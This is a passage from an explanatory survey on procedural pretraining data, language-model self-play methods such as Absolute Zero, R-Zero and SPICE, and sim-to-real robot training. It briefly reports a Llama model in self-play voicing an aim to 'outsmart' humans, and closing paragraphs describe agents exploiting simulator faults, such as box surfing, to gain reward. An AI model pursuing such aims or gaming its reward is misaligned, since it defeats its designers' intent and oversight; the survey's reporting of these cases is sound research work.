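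They also tested whether procedural data justifies the computation it uses. When they added it to a fixed amount of text, with each method at its best starting weights, it helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text but not at one billion. When they fixed the total computation instead, using part of it on procedural data never lowered the loss on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, training on them repeatedly worked better than adding procedural data. A model with 881 million weights, trained on 50 billion tokens, also gained nothing when 1% of those tokens came from brackets or automata.

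Some of this contradicts the comparison in which automata beat extra web text. The researchers in that comparison reset the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) between the two phases, even when both used text. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset made the text-only model worse. Yamaguchi and colleagues used the same kind of reset and did not vary the starting weights, so their gains may be somewhat inflated too. But their largest model was eight times the size of Stern and colleagues' largest, and they measured benchmark scores, which can improve even when the loss does not fall. The evidence therefore best supports a small improvement in retrieving information from context, and gives much weaker support to the claim that procedural data can replace a large share of text.

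The two latest studies also differ on timing. Stern and colleagues found that models lose their skill at the procedural tasks once training on text begins. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout preserved the skill but did not significantly improve text prediction. Shinnick and colleagues found that mixing was far less effective on multi-step questions than a separate first phase of procedural training, so their models must have retained something useful from that phase.

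### Searching the space of programs

In all these studies, people chose how to generate the data. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, by Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), describes a system that learns what to generate. One network, the generator, writes computer programs, and another, the learner, predicts their output. Both start from random weights and never train on natural data, whereas some self-play methods begin with a pretrained language model.

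The idea comes from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It uses a universal Turing machine U, a simple computer that can run any computation given the right program and enough time and memory. To predict how a sequence x continues, one considers every program p whose output begins with x and gives it the weight

2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the program's length in bits. These weights are the Solomonoff prior. A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one, so after 01010101 the prediction strongly favours another 01, because "repeat 01" is a short program. Nobody can carry this out exactly, since there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. Cowsik and colleagues hope that a network can approximate it by training on the output of many programs.

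Their programming language has eight basic instructions, which move along a tape of numbers, change a number, repeat a loop, and read or print. They added ten shortcuts for common combinations. Every string of instructions runs, and the machine stops after a fixed number of steps. For example, the program

+[.++]

adds 1 to a cell that starts at 0, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2. Its output is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. Programs can also read random numbers, so the same program may produce different outputs.

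Each round of training has three steps:

1. The system collects new programs from the generator, slightly altered copies of earlier successful programs, and some older programs for repetition.
2. It runs them, and the learner takes one training step on predicting their output.
3. The generator receives a reward for each program and becomes more likely to write programs like the rewarded ones. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from a version of the Solomonoff prior.

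### Why difficulty alone is a bad reward

Rewarding the generator for the learner's error would favor sequences the learner can't yet predict, but it would also favor random numbers, which no learner can ever predict. The generator could keep earning a high reward for noise while the learner learned nothing. Proposers such as the one in *Absolute Zero* partly avoid this because they get no reward for tasks the solver always fails. Sequence prediction has no clear line between success and failure, and a program can always raise the error by mixing a little noise into a regular sequence.

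Cowsik and colleagues instead reward sequences that would push the learner further along the path it has been taking. In round e, a program with output y earns

r = |⟨∇L(y; θ_e), P ⊙ (θ_⌊e/2⌋ − θ_e)⟩|.

Here θ_e is the learner's current list of weights and θ_⌊e/2⌋ is the list from halfway through the training so far. L is the learner's prediction error, and its gradient ∇L shows how the error would change if each weight increased slightly. P multiplies each weight's movement by the optimiser's current step size for that weight. The angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

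Suppose the learner has only two weights, which have moved from (0, 0) to (3, 1). Ignoring P, the past weights minus the current ones are (−3, −1).

| Program's output | Gradient | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Extends a pattern the learner has begun to learn | (−0.2, −0.1) | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Random numbers | (0.1, −0.3) | −0.3 + 0.3 = 0 |
| A sequence the learner already predicts perfectly | (0, 0) | 0 |

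The first gradient shows that increasing both weights further would reduce the error. Noise also produces large gradients, but they point in no consistent direction, so in a comparison with the learner's long-term movement, the contributions from many weights should mostly cancel out. This is an intuition rather than a proof, and the researchers chose the reward after trying several at small scale.

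They then tested it against alternatives in learners with one million weights. The scores are in bits per byte, where guessing all 256 possible bytes with equal probability costs 8 and lower is better:

| Reward for the generator | Web text | C code | Images | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 5.34 | 4.16 | 5.96 | 2.20 |
| The same without the absolute value | 5.06 | 4.10 | 6.14 | 2.21 |
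| The same rewards, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 7.14 | 3.26 |
| Alignment with the latest step only | 6.39 | 4.95 | 7.22 | 3.35 |
| Actual fall in error after a training step | 7.40 | 6.37 | 7.59 | 4.14 |
| No generator, only random programs | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.83 | 7.09 |
| Gradient alignment with the sign reversed | 10.62 | 10.60 | 10.59 | 11.00 |

Some runs with the fourth and fifth rewards failed outright, which makes their averages look worse. The shuffled rewards in the third row carry no information about which programs are useful, yet they preserved about three quarters of the improvement over random programs on web text, even more on C code, and only about a third on images. The reward clearly helps, but much of the gain seems to come from other parts of the system, perhaps from repeating and altering old programs.

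### Scaling curves

Cowsik and colleagues trained models of several sizes, all below 25 million weights, for up to 34 billion tokens, and sometimes averaged the predictions of several models. For each amount of computation C they took the lowest error that any combination had reached, and fitted

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

E is a floor that more computation can't get below, A sets the size of the error above the floor, and α sets how fast that error shrinks as the computation C grows. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the error above the floor by 10^(−α). On web text α was 0.123, and 10^(−0.123) is about 0.75, so ten times the computation removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. If the floor were 2 bits and the total error 5, ten times the computation would reduce the total to about 4.26 bits and a hundred times to about 3.70. Halving the error above the floor would take about 280 times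 the computation.

| Test data | Exponent with self-play | Published exponents for training on such data | Reduction above the floor per tenfold computation, with self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 | 25% |
| Images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 | 28% |
| 8-bit audio | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 | 45% |
| Formal proofs (Metamath) | 0.129 | 0.17 | 26% |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 | 23% |
| DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 | 63% |

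The exponents are similar to, and often higher than, those for models trained directly on natural data. But an exponent measures only how quickly the error approaches its floor, and Cowsik and colleagues expect a higher floor without natural data, so a higher exponent does not make self-play a better way to learn about text or images. The estimates are also rather unstable, since the same images gave 0.145 with one arrangement of their colour values and 0.066 with another. DNA is an outlier, perhaps because the test uses only eight symbols and a model can reduce its error a lot just by learning that.

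Natural data affected the results in one way, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate and batch size by measuring the error on web text and DNA. This does not break the rule for data-free training, since no natural data changed the weights, but the settings reflect what works on real data. Images, audio and music were not used to choose the settings, so their curves are cleaner evidence of transfer.

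Two baselines used the same selection method with fixed generators. In the first, the learner trained on programs drawn at random from the Solomonoff-style prior, in the same language, and improved much more slowly than in self-play. Random sampling produced no Fibonacci-like or geometric sequences in 164 million programs, while the trained generator had found both by round 512, after about half a million new programs. The second baseline used random grammars, a generator designed by people. It beat self-play on text and code but did worse on images, music, audio and speech.

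Self-play also produced learners that could learn new tasks from examples in the input, without any change to their weights. They became almost perfect at reversing strings and looking up values in a list. When tested on adding two numbers, the learner first repeated common bytes, then copied earlier ones, and began to add correctly after about eight examples. The learners from the two baselines could not learn all of these tasks.

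A 24-million-weight model needed less data to converge when a first phase of self-play preceded training on natural data. It needed 320 million tokens instead of 496 million for audio, and 421 million instead of 588 million for images. Its lead in accuracy over the model trained without self-play had narrowed considerably by the end. The comparison also excludes the computation for self-play, which the researchers treat as a one-time requirement, so it does not resolve the objection that Stern and colleagues raised.

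### Better prediction without facts

Cowsik and colleagues explain the curves by dividing what a model learns into universal structure, such as repetition and nesting, and contingent information, which depends on the particular world that produced the data. They propose the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ,

where N is the number of weights, D_c the amount of contingent information and D_u the amount of universal structure in the training data. A, B and C are constants here, and the exponents are separate from those in the table. Self-play can increase D_u as long as computation lasts, but D_c stays fixed, so the third term becomes part of the floor. The formula is consistent with the curves, but the researchers did not measure the two quantities separately.

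Training on programs doesn't teach a model to complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" rather than "Adelaide", because a program that prints one name is about as short as a program that prints the other. If the right name appeared earlier in the passage, the model may be able to copy it. It can also predict English better as a passage goes on, by using the letters and words that recur. Both abilities lower its error on text without giving it any lasting knowledge of the world.

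In pre-pretraining, the model learns facts from the human text it trains on afterward, along with whatever that text reveals about the people who wrote it. A model trained only on programs learns nothing specific about people, which is what the STEM AI proposal aims for. But it also learns no chemistry or biology beyond what follows from pure computation, so a scientific system would still need measurements or a simulator built from them.

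## Language models that set their own tasks

A small network with random weights can learn to write programs and predict their output, but a pretrained language model can start with much harder programs because it has already been trained on human code and explanations of it. Several groups have trained such models further on tasks that the models generate themselves. These methods improve scores on mathematics and coding tests, though the gains depend heavily on the starting model and often stop after a few rounds.

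### How Absolute Zero works

Zhao and colleagues build each task from a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might add up the squares of a list of numbers, so that the input [1, 2] gives 5. There are three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** the solver sees the program and the output and looks for an input. Any input that gives the right output counts, so [2, 1] is as good as [1, 2].
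- **Induction:** the solver sees a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, then writes a program. Python tests the program on further pairs.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Acting as proposer, the model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different program and input. For induction, it takes an earlier program and writes new inputs and a description.
2. Python runs the program to find the output. The system rejects programs that crash, load certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.
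3. Acting as solver, the same model attempts the tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights using the rewards from both roles.

The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the required format, and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it is 0 when the solver succeeds in none or all of its attempts. For example, if the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.75 for two successes and 0.25 for six.

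The variety of the tasks seems to matter more than this reward. An ordinary model with seven billion weights averaged 46.8 after training with the full method. When Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer, the score fell only to 45.4. It fell to 43.8 when the proposer could not see earlier tasks, and to 43.3 when the solver practised only deduction.

### Gains and comparisons

The main results use versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of language models specialised in programming. The scores average the results on coding and mathematics tests:

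| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | 40.2 | 50.4 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion weights | 40.1 | 53.3 | +13.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion weights | 16.0 | 19.2 | +3.2 |

Most of the improvement was in mathematics, although all the training tasks were about code. The largest model gained 22.8 points in mathematics and 3.6 in coding.

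Zhao and colleagues also compared the 7-billion-weight model with models of the same size that had trained on problems selected by people. Its score of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had trained on 57,000 problems. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary Qwen model, while the model that scored 50.4 started from the coding version. Starting from the ordinary model, Absolute Zero reached 46.8, 1.8 points below Open-Reasoner-Zero. Among models that started from the coding version, it beat the best competitor by about six points. Training on self-set tasks can therefore be competitive with training on human-selected ones, but which does better depends on the starting model.

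The method improves mathematics scores less for some other models. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested it on two models derived from Llama and reported gains of only 0.6 and 0.2 points in mathematics, but 8.6 and 6.7 points in general reasoning.

The Llama model in Zhao and colleagues' experiments also produced some disturbing reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such training still needs human oversight. A few strange passages are weak evidence that the model had any such goal, but they do show that a model trained on Python puzzles can still produce text about outwitting people.

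### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" is accurate only for the self-play phase, because the starting model had already learned Python, mathematics and English from human text. That earlier training strongly affects the results. The coding version of Qwen began 3.6 points behind the ordinary version in mathematics but finished 0.7 points ahead after the same self-play. Its extra training on human code apparently made it better at learning from its own programs.

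R-Zero relies on human text even more visibly, although Huang and colleagues describe it as generating its training data "from scratch". Its instructions tell the model to act as an expert who sets competition problems, to avoid famous contest questions, and to write a problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. A model can follow these instructions only if it has already learned about competitions, contest questions and students.

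### New ability or more reliable answers

A higher test score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more often finds solutions it could already find occasionally. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But if each model gets 100 attempts at each problem and needs only one success, the base model averages about 82% and the trained model only 50%. The trained model is more reliable but solves fewer kinds of problem.

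In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) ran this test on the 3- and 7-billion-weight versions of Absolute Zero. The trained models did better than the base models with few attempts but worse with many. The difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that self-play removed any ability, but it also gives no sign that self-play added any.

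This is part of a wider dispute about reinforcement learning with a verifier. Chae and colleagues cite studies that attribute its gains mainly to "sharpening", or raising the probability of good answers the model already produces. They also argue formally that self-play cannot find a solution to which the base model gives zero probability. But a language model normally gives every possible sequence some probability, so in practice the limit applies to solutions too rare to turn up during training. AlphaZero also started with an untrained network that gave some probability to every legal move, and it learned to play chess at a superhuman level. A language model might likewise reach rare solutions gradually, if easier tasks first made the necessary steps more common, and results from two small models are too little evidence to rule this out.

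Even pure sharpening is useful when nobody can check a hundred answers to find the right one. But sharpening reduces the variety that further learning depends on. Chae and colleagues found that the models' choices became steadily more predictable during self-play, which leaves fewer unusual attempts to reward. Predictability increased more slowly when they did not train the proposer.

### Wrong labels in R-Zero

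Python gives Absolute Zero reliable answers, but it also limits the tasks to code. R-Zero removes the code interpreter and takes the model's most common answer as correct. It starts with two copies of the same model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. Each round has three steps:

1. The challenger trains for five steps. It earns most when half of the solver's ten answers agree with the most common one, and less if it writes similarly worded questions in the same batch.
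2. It writes 8,000 questions. R-Zero keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree, and labels each with the most common answer.
3. The solver trains for 15 steps and earns a reward whenever its answer matches the label.

If the correct answer to a question is 12, but five of the ten attempts give 14 and four give 12, training rewards the solver for answering 14. The selection makes such errors more likely because it favours questions on which the solver's answers differ.

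Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the labels. The share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third, as the questions became harder. The main model, with four billion weights, improved for three rounds and then declined sharply in the fourth, while a model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline after the first. Chengsong Huang acknowledged to VentureBeat that this is a fundamental problem for self-evolving models.

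Wrong labels cannot fully explain the decline. In a separate check with Gemini, about 71% of the smallest model's labels were correct when it began to get worse, while the larger model was still improving with fewer than half of its labels correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce variety or amplify a model's biases.

Using one model for both roles worked less well than using two. The single model's performance peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its labels were correct, compared with 49% for the two models. Absolute Zero can safely combine the roles because Python, rather than the model, supplies the answers.

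### Repetitive questions and R-Diverse

R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions, and only within a batch. The challenger can therefore reuse questions from earlier rounds or put the same problem in different words. For example, it might ask about ten chickens and rabbits with 28 legs, then about ten motorcycles and cars with 28 wheels. Both questions reduce to the equations x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28, so the solver learns almost nothing new from the second.

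In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether new questions were equivalent to similar ones from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% during training, even as the penalty for repetition fell.

The R-Diverse method keeps a memory of past questions. A separate language model turns each new question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, so the chicken question and the motorcycle question produce nearly the same code. Another network converts the code into a list of numbers, and the challenger loses reward if this list is too close to those in memory. The solver also retrains on some of the old questions so that it does not forget them.

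R-Diverse improved through all five rounds that Li and colleagues ran. With the four-billion-weight model, its mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 52.6. R-Zero's score peaked at 49.1 but fell to 42.9 by the fifth round, losing nearly all of its gain. Since both methods take their labels from majority votes, the difference suggests that repetition causes much of the decline. R-Diverse reduced repetition but did not eliminate it, and 53% of its questions were still repeats at the end.

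### J-Zero and its trained judge

Majority voting does not work for essays or advice, where two good answers may have little in common. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge, a neural network that scores each answer. The solver learns to earn high scores, and the challenger learns to write tasks on which the solver scores poorly. A fixed judge would eventually be unable to distinguish the solver's better answers from its worse ones, so J-Zero trains the judge too.

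The judge learns from pairs of answers, which the system ranks by how it produced them. In some pairs, the system ranks the solver's answer above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering. For other pairs, it divides a task into parts, has the solver answer each part and combines the results, then ranks the combined answer above the solver's direct answer.

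These rankings are not always right. When Chu and colleagues checked them against the judgements of Claude Opus 4.8, the combined answer won only 21% of the comparisons in the first round, but more than half from the fourth round and about 70–80% later. The solver beat the challenger in 88% of comparisons at first and about 66% later, so at every stage the system had one reasonably dependable kind of pair.

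J-Zero improved through all ten rounds, whereas R-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. J-Zero raised the four-billion-parameter model's average from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers, and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

The full title of *J-Zero* also includes "zero data", but its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A version that never updated this judge still achieved 82% of the full version's gain on checkable tests and 60% on open-ended tasks. Much of the improvement therefore came from training against a judge that had already learned human preferences. Updating the judge mattered mainly after the third round, when the version with the fixed judge levelled off.

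### SPICE and human documents

In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that closed loops stall because factual errors build up when a model trains on its own unchecked answers, and because a challenger with the same knowledge as the solver has trouble writing questions that the solver finds hard. In their method, the challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, then writes a question whose answer comes from the passage. The solver must answer without seeing the passage.

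In one example, the passage gives the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the challenger generated a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, from the same passage, it generated a problem about the distance to a star that is exactly covered by a planet's moon during an eclipse. Solving it required working out that the ratio of diameter to distance must be the same for the moon and the star.

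The challenger's reward also differs from Absolute Zero's. If the solver's success rate is s, a valid question earns

exp(−(s(1 − s) − 0.25)² / 0.02).

This reward is highest, at 1, when half the attempts succeed. It is about 0.82 for either two or six successes in eight, whereas Absolute Zero's reward is three times as high for two as for six. Within SPICE, this reward led to scores of 50.6 in mathematics and 35.0 in general reasoning, compared with 48.2 and 30.8 using Absolute Zero's reward. But when Chae and colleagues changed Absolute Zero's own reward to favour a 50% success rate, accuracy fell by 2%, so the best target success rate probably depends on the rest of the system.

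Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same four-billion-weight model:

| Training | Average over 11 tests |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 |
| Questions from a fixed model with 32 billion weights | 43.0 |
| SPICE | 44.9 |

In a separate experiment, SPICE reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. The documents therefore help, though some of the larger gains that Liu and colleagues report for other models may come mostly from learning to give answers in the expected form. For example, a small Llama-derived model scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond before training and 26.8% afterwards, but guessing should score about 25% because each question has four options.

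The methods also differ in how long they kept improving:

| Method | Source of the reward | Longest reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | More than 200 steps, for the two larger Qwen models |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | 3 rounds (45 solver steps) |
| R-Diverse | Majority vote | All 5 rounds (75 solver steps) |
| J-Zero | Trained judge | All 10 rounds (150 solver steps) |
| SPICE | Documents | All 640 steps |

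The step counts are only roughly comparable, because the methods involve different amounts of work per step and three of the five experiments ended before any decline. But in the two longest runs, the answers come from outside the model, which fits Liu and colleagues' explanation of why closed loops stall.

Python can supply such answers without human text, but only for questions about code. SPICE covers a much wider range of subjects by drawing its questions and answers from documents that people wrote, so its training is no longer data-free. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents, takes a similar approach. It attributes the weak results of earlier self-play methods on open-domain questions to a lack of varied data and tools, and has its model practise with a search tool on questions it writes itself.

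## Learning to act in simulated worlds

Absolute Zero gets exact answers from Python, but a robot that learns in a physics simulator gets only approximate ones. Its policy can do well in the simulator but badly on the real robot. Researchers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

### From the simulator to the machine

The simulator stores the position and velocity of every part of the robot. Training repeats four steps, often many times per simulated second:

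1. The policy receives what the robot's sensors would measure, such as the angle of each joint.
2. It outputs a command for each motor.
3. The simulator calculates the resulting forces and moves every part forward by a fraction of a second.
4. A program calculates the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights.

Engineers then copy the finished network to the robot and connect it to the real sensors and motors.

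Simulated robots don't break, and many can practise at once. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) flew 100 simulated drones in parallel, which took 100 million steps in 50 minutes on one workstation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used about 13,000 years of simulated experience to train OpenAI's robot hand.

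The simulator also has exact values for quantities that a real robot can only estimate. Both projects gave these values to a second network, which evaluated the policy during training and was not used on the robot.

### Domain randomization

Nobody can measure a robot's friction, mass, delays and sensor noise perfectly. Domain randomization deals with this by training in many slightly different simulators. The program draws each setting from a range, runs the policy, and draws new settings for the next run. Training maximises

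E_{λ∼P} [J(π, λ)],

where λ is the list of settings, P is the distribution they come from, and J is the total reward that policy π earns with those settings.

Suppose a gripper has to hold a one-newton block between two fingers. If each finger presses with force F and the friction coefficient is μ, the fingers can support a weight of up to 2μF. The reward is 1 for holding the block, minus 0.1 for every newton of F. If μ is always 0.5 in training, the best force is one newton. If μ varies uniformly between 0.25 and 1, the best single force is two newtons, which is just enough to hold the most slippery block.

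| Training | Force | Reward at μ = 0.5 | Reward at μ = 0.25 | Reward at μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0.5 only | 1 newton | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| μ from 0.25 to 1 | 2 newtons | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Randomization lowers the score on the block with μ = 0.5 by 0.1, because the gripper squeezes harder than it needs to. But the gripper can now hold every block in the training range. It still drops the block with μ = 0.2, because nothing in training required a stronger grip.

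OpenAI's vision network, which estimates the cube's position from camera images, had the same trade-off. Without randomization, its estimates of the cube's orientation were off by about 4° on simulated images but 129° on real ones. With randomized lighting, colours and camera positions, the error rose to 6.5° on simulated images and fell to 7.8° on real ones.

The behaviour needed in the real world must also be needed somewhere within the simulated ranges, but the real world doesn't have to match any one set of simulated settings exactly. With something as complicated as a Rubik's cube, it never will. Wide ranges can hurt a policy less if it has memory, because it can adapt as it goes. For example, the gripper could start with a light grip and squeeze harder only if the block began to slip.

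### OpenAI's robot hand

A standard program worked out the moves to solve the Rubik's cube, and OpenAI trained the robot hand only to carry them out, by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. The policy learned without recordings of human hands. It earned reward for bringing the cube closer to the next position, with a bonus of 5 for reaching it and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube.

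Akkaya and colleagues had previously chosen the randomization ranges by hand. This time they used automatic domain randomization, which starts with a single simulator based on measurements of the real robot and gradually widens the ranges:

1. The program picks one setting, such as the mass of the cube, and fixes it at one end of its current range. It draws the other settings at random.
2. It tests the policy there and stores the result.
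3. Once it has enough results for that end of the range, it takes their average. If the average is above an upper threshold, it widens the range. If the average is below a lower threshold, it narrows the range.

By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (it is about 9.8 on Earth), and the cube's mass from 36 to 158 grams. Starting with wide ranges would have made learning much slower, as the team confirmed on the easier task of turning a block.

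The block task also shows that a simulated score can be a poor guide to real performance. After equal training time, the policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successful turns in simulation and 2.7 on the real hand, while the policy with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. An older policy, which had averaged 18.8 successful turns on the real hand, averaged only 4.0 when the team retested it, presumably because the hardware and simulation had changed.

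For the Rubik's cube, each policy had ten attempts at a sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips. The hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it, which is as hard as solving it.

| Ranges and training time | How the system tracked the faces | Average successful moves | Completed at least half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
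| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Automatic, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The best policy completed the full sequence only twice, using a specially built cube and a motion-capture system that tracked the fingertips. The test was harder than usual because almost any scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 quarter turns.

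The policy learned to adapt. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about four seconds each. It slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory partway through. They also trained a small network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its predictions were little better than guessing at the start, but over 80% accurate after a few seconds of handling. The real hand could make some moves while wearing a rubber glove or with several fingers tied together, although the researchers did not measure how often it succeeded.

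### The Swift racing drone

Kaufmann and colleagues used real flights of their drone, Swift, to make the simulator match that drone more closely, rather than training a controller that could fly many possible drones.

Swift's control policy is a small network that receives the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation, along with the location of the next gate. It earns reward for approaching the gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and loses reward for crashing. After the first round of training, the researchers corrected the simulator:

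1. The policy flew the real drone around the track for about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position.
2. The researchers compared these recordings with the drone's own position estimates and fitted a statistical model of the errors.
3. They also compared the drone's real acceleration with the simulator's prediction. For any new situation, the corrected simulator finds the five most similar recorded moments and adds their average difference to its prediction. If the real drone had accelerated by 0.8 metres per second squared less than predicted in those moments, for example, the simulator would subtract 0.8.
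4. The policy trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

A policy trained in simulation flew the drone during these 50 seconds, so the data contained no human flying. The researchers had already used other real flights on the same track to fit the simulator's model of air resistance and similar effects.

Swift then raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track:

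| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision with a gate or the other drone. The policy receives no information about its opponent, so it takes the same risks whether it is ahead or behind.

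The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, but the conditions were not quite equal. Swift reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and it had a motion sensor, while the pilots on the ground couldn't feel the drone move. But the pilots' cameras produced four times as many images per second. The pilots also coped better with unexpected events. They could continue after a crash if the drone still worked, whereas Swift had not trained for this, and a change in lighting could make its vision system fail.

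In simulated tests, a policy trained with domain randomization could not finish a single lap once the researchers added realistic sensor errors or aerodynamic effects. This comparison gave Swift an advantage because it had trained on the same model of sensor errors that the test used. Even when the other methods also had access to this model, only Swift reliably completed the track.

Randomization can still work for drones. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) describes an earlier racing system whose vision network trained only on randomized, unrealistic-looking images and then worked on a real drone. In *SkyDreamer* (2025), Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues trained a single system in simulation to fly from camera input. On real drones, it reached 21 metres per second and accelerations of 6 g. It could estimate how much power the battery could still deliver as it drained and adjust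 its path, much as OpenAI's hand adapted to an unfamiliar cube.

### XLand and its adaptive agent

Domain randomization varies the physics but usually keeps the task the same. DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D world, varies the task as well. A program generates the landscape, the objects, the other players and the goals (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*).

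Each goal combines simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. A goal can offer several options, each with its own conditions, and the reward at any moment is

r = max_i min_j φ_ij,

where φ_ij is 1 if condition j of option i is true and 0 otherwise. The agent thus earns 1 whenever every condition of at least one option is true. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's only condition is that it sees the hider, and the hider's is that the seeker does not see it.

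Stooke and colleagues trained agents on about 700,000 games and tested them on 11,746 generated tasks and 42 that people had designed. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, including versions of capture the flag, which it had never played. But an agent earns some reward if it meets its goal for just one of a game's 900 steps. The researchers also scored the agent relative to their other trained agents, so a high score does not necessarily mean it played well by human standards.

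DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team then added rules to XLand that an agent may have to discover (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For example, when a yellow sphere touches or comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube might appear. The program can hide some or all of a rule from the agent. With these rules, XLand has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

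The team's agent, AdA, attempts the same task up to six times in a row during training. It remembers its earlier attempts, so it can experiment in the first and use what it found in the rest. In tests, it does this without any change to its weights.

Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to be useful, so the program selects tasks in one of two ways. The simpler method compares AdA's score with that of a player that does nothing, which can rule out a task where the player starts next to the object it has to find. The other method keeps a collection of tasks with high estimated regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and AdA's. A new task replaces the one with the lowest estimate only if its own estimate is higher. Regret is a better guide than a low score, because an impossible task has a low score but no regret. The best possible score is usually unknown, however,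 so the program estimates regret from signs such as errors in AdA's predictions.

AdA learned without human demonstrations. It started from random weights and at first learned partly from a smaller agent trained in the same way. On new tasks designed by people, it improved within minutes, about as fast as human players who had practised in XLand. This is strong evidence that generated tasks can teach an agent to experiment. But the test tasks had the same kinds of objects, controls and physics as the training tasks, so the results don't show that AdA could adapt to a different world.

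### Exploiting faults in the simulator

Agents also learn to exploit errors in the simulator if this earns them more reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, many directly from the researchers involved.

OpenAI researchers built a game of hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, the physics engine also used for the robot hand. The playing area originally had no boundary, so the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the area. Later, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it over to the hiders' shelter, which worked because agents could push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders learned to remove a ramp from the game by pushing it through a corner of the outer wall at the right angle.

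A robot that learned such tricks in simulation could not use them in reality. Domain randomization should discourage tricks that depend on an exact friction or mass, because those tricks would fail in most versions of the simulator. It would not stop box surfing, because agents could push themselves through the air in every version.

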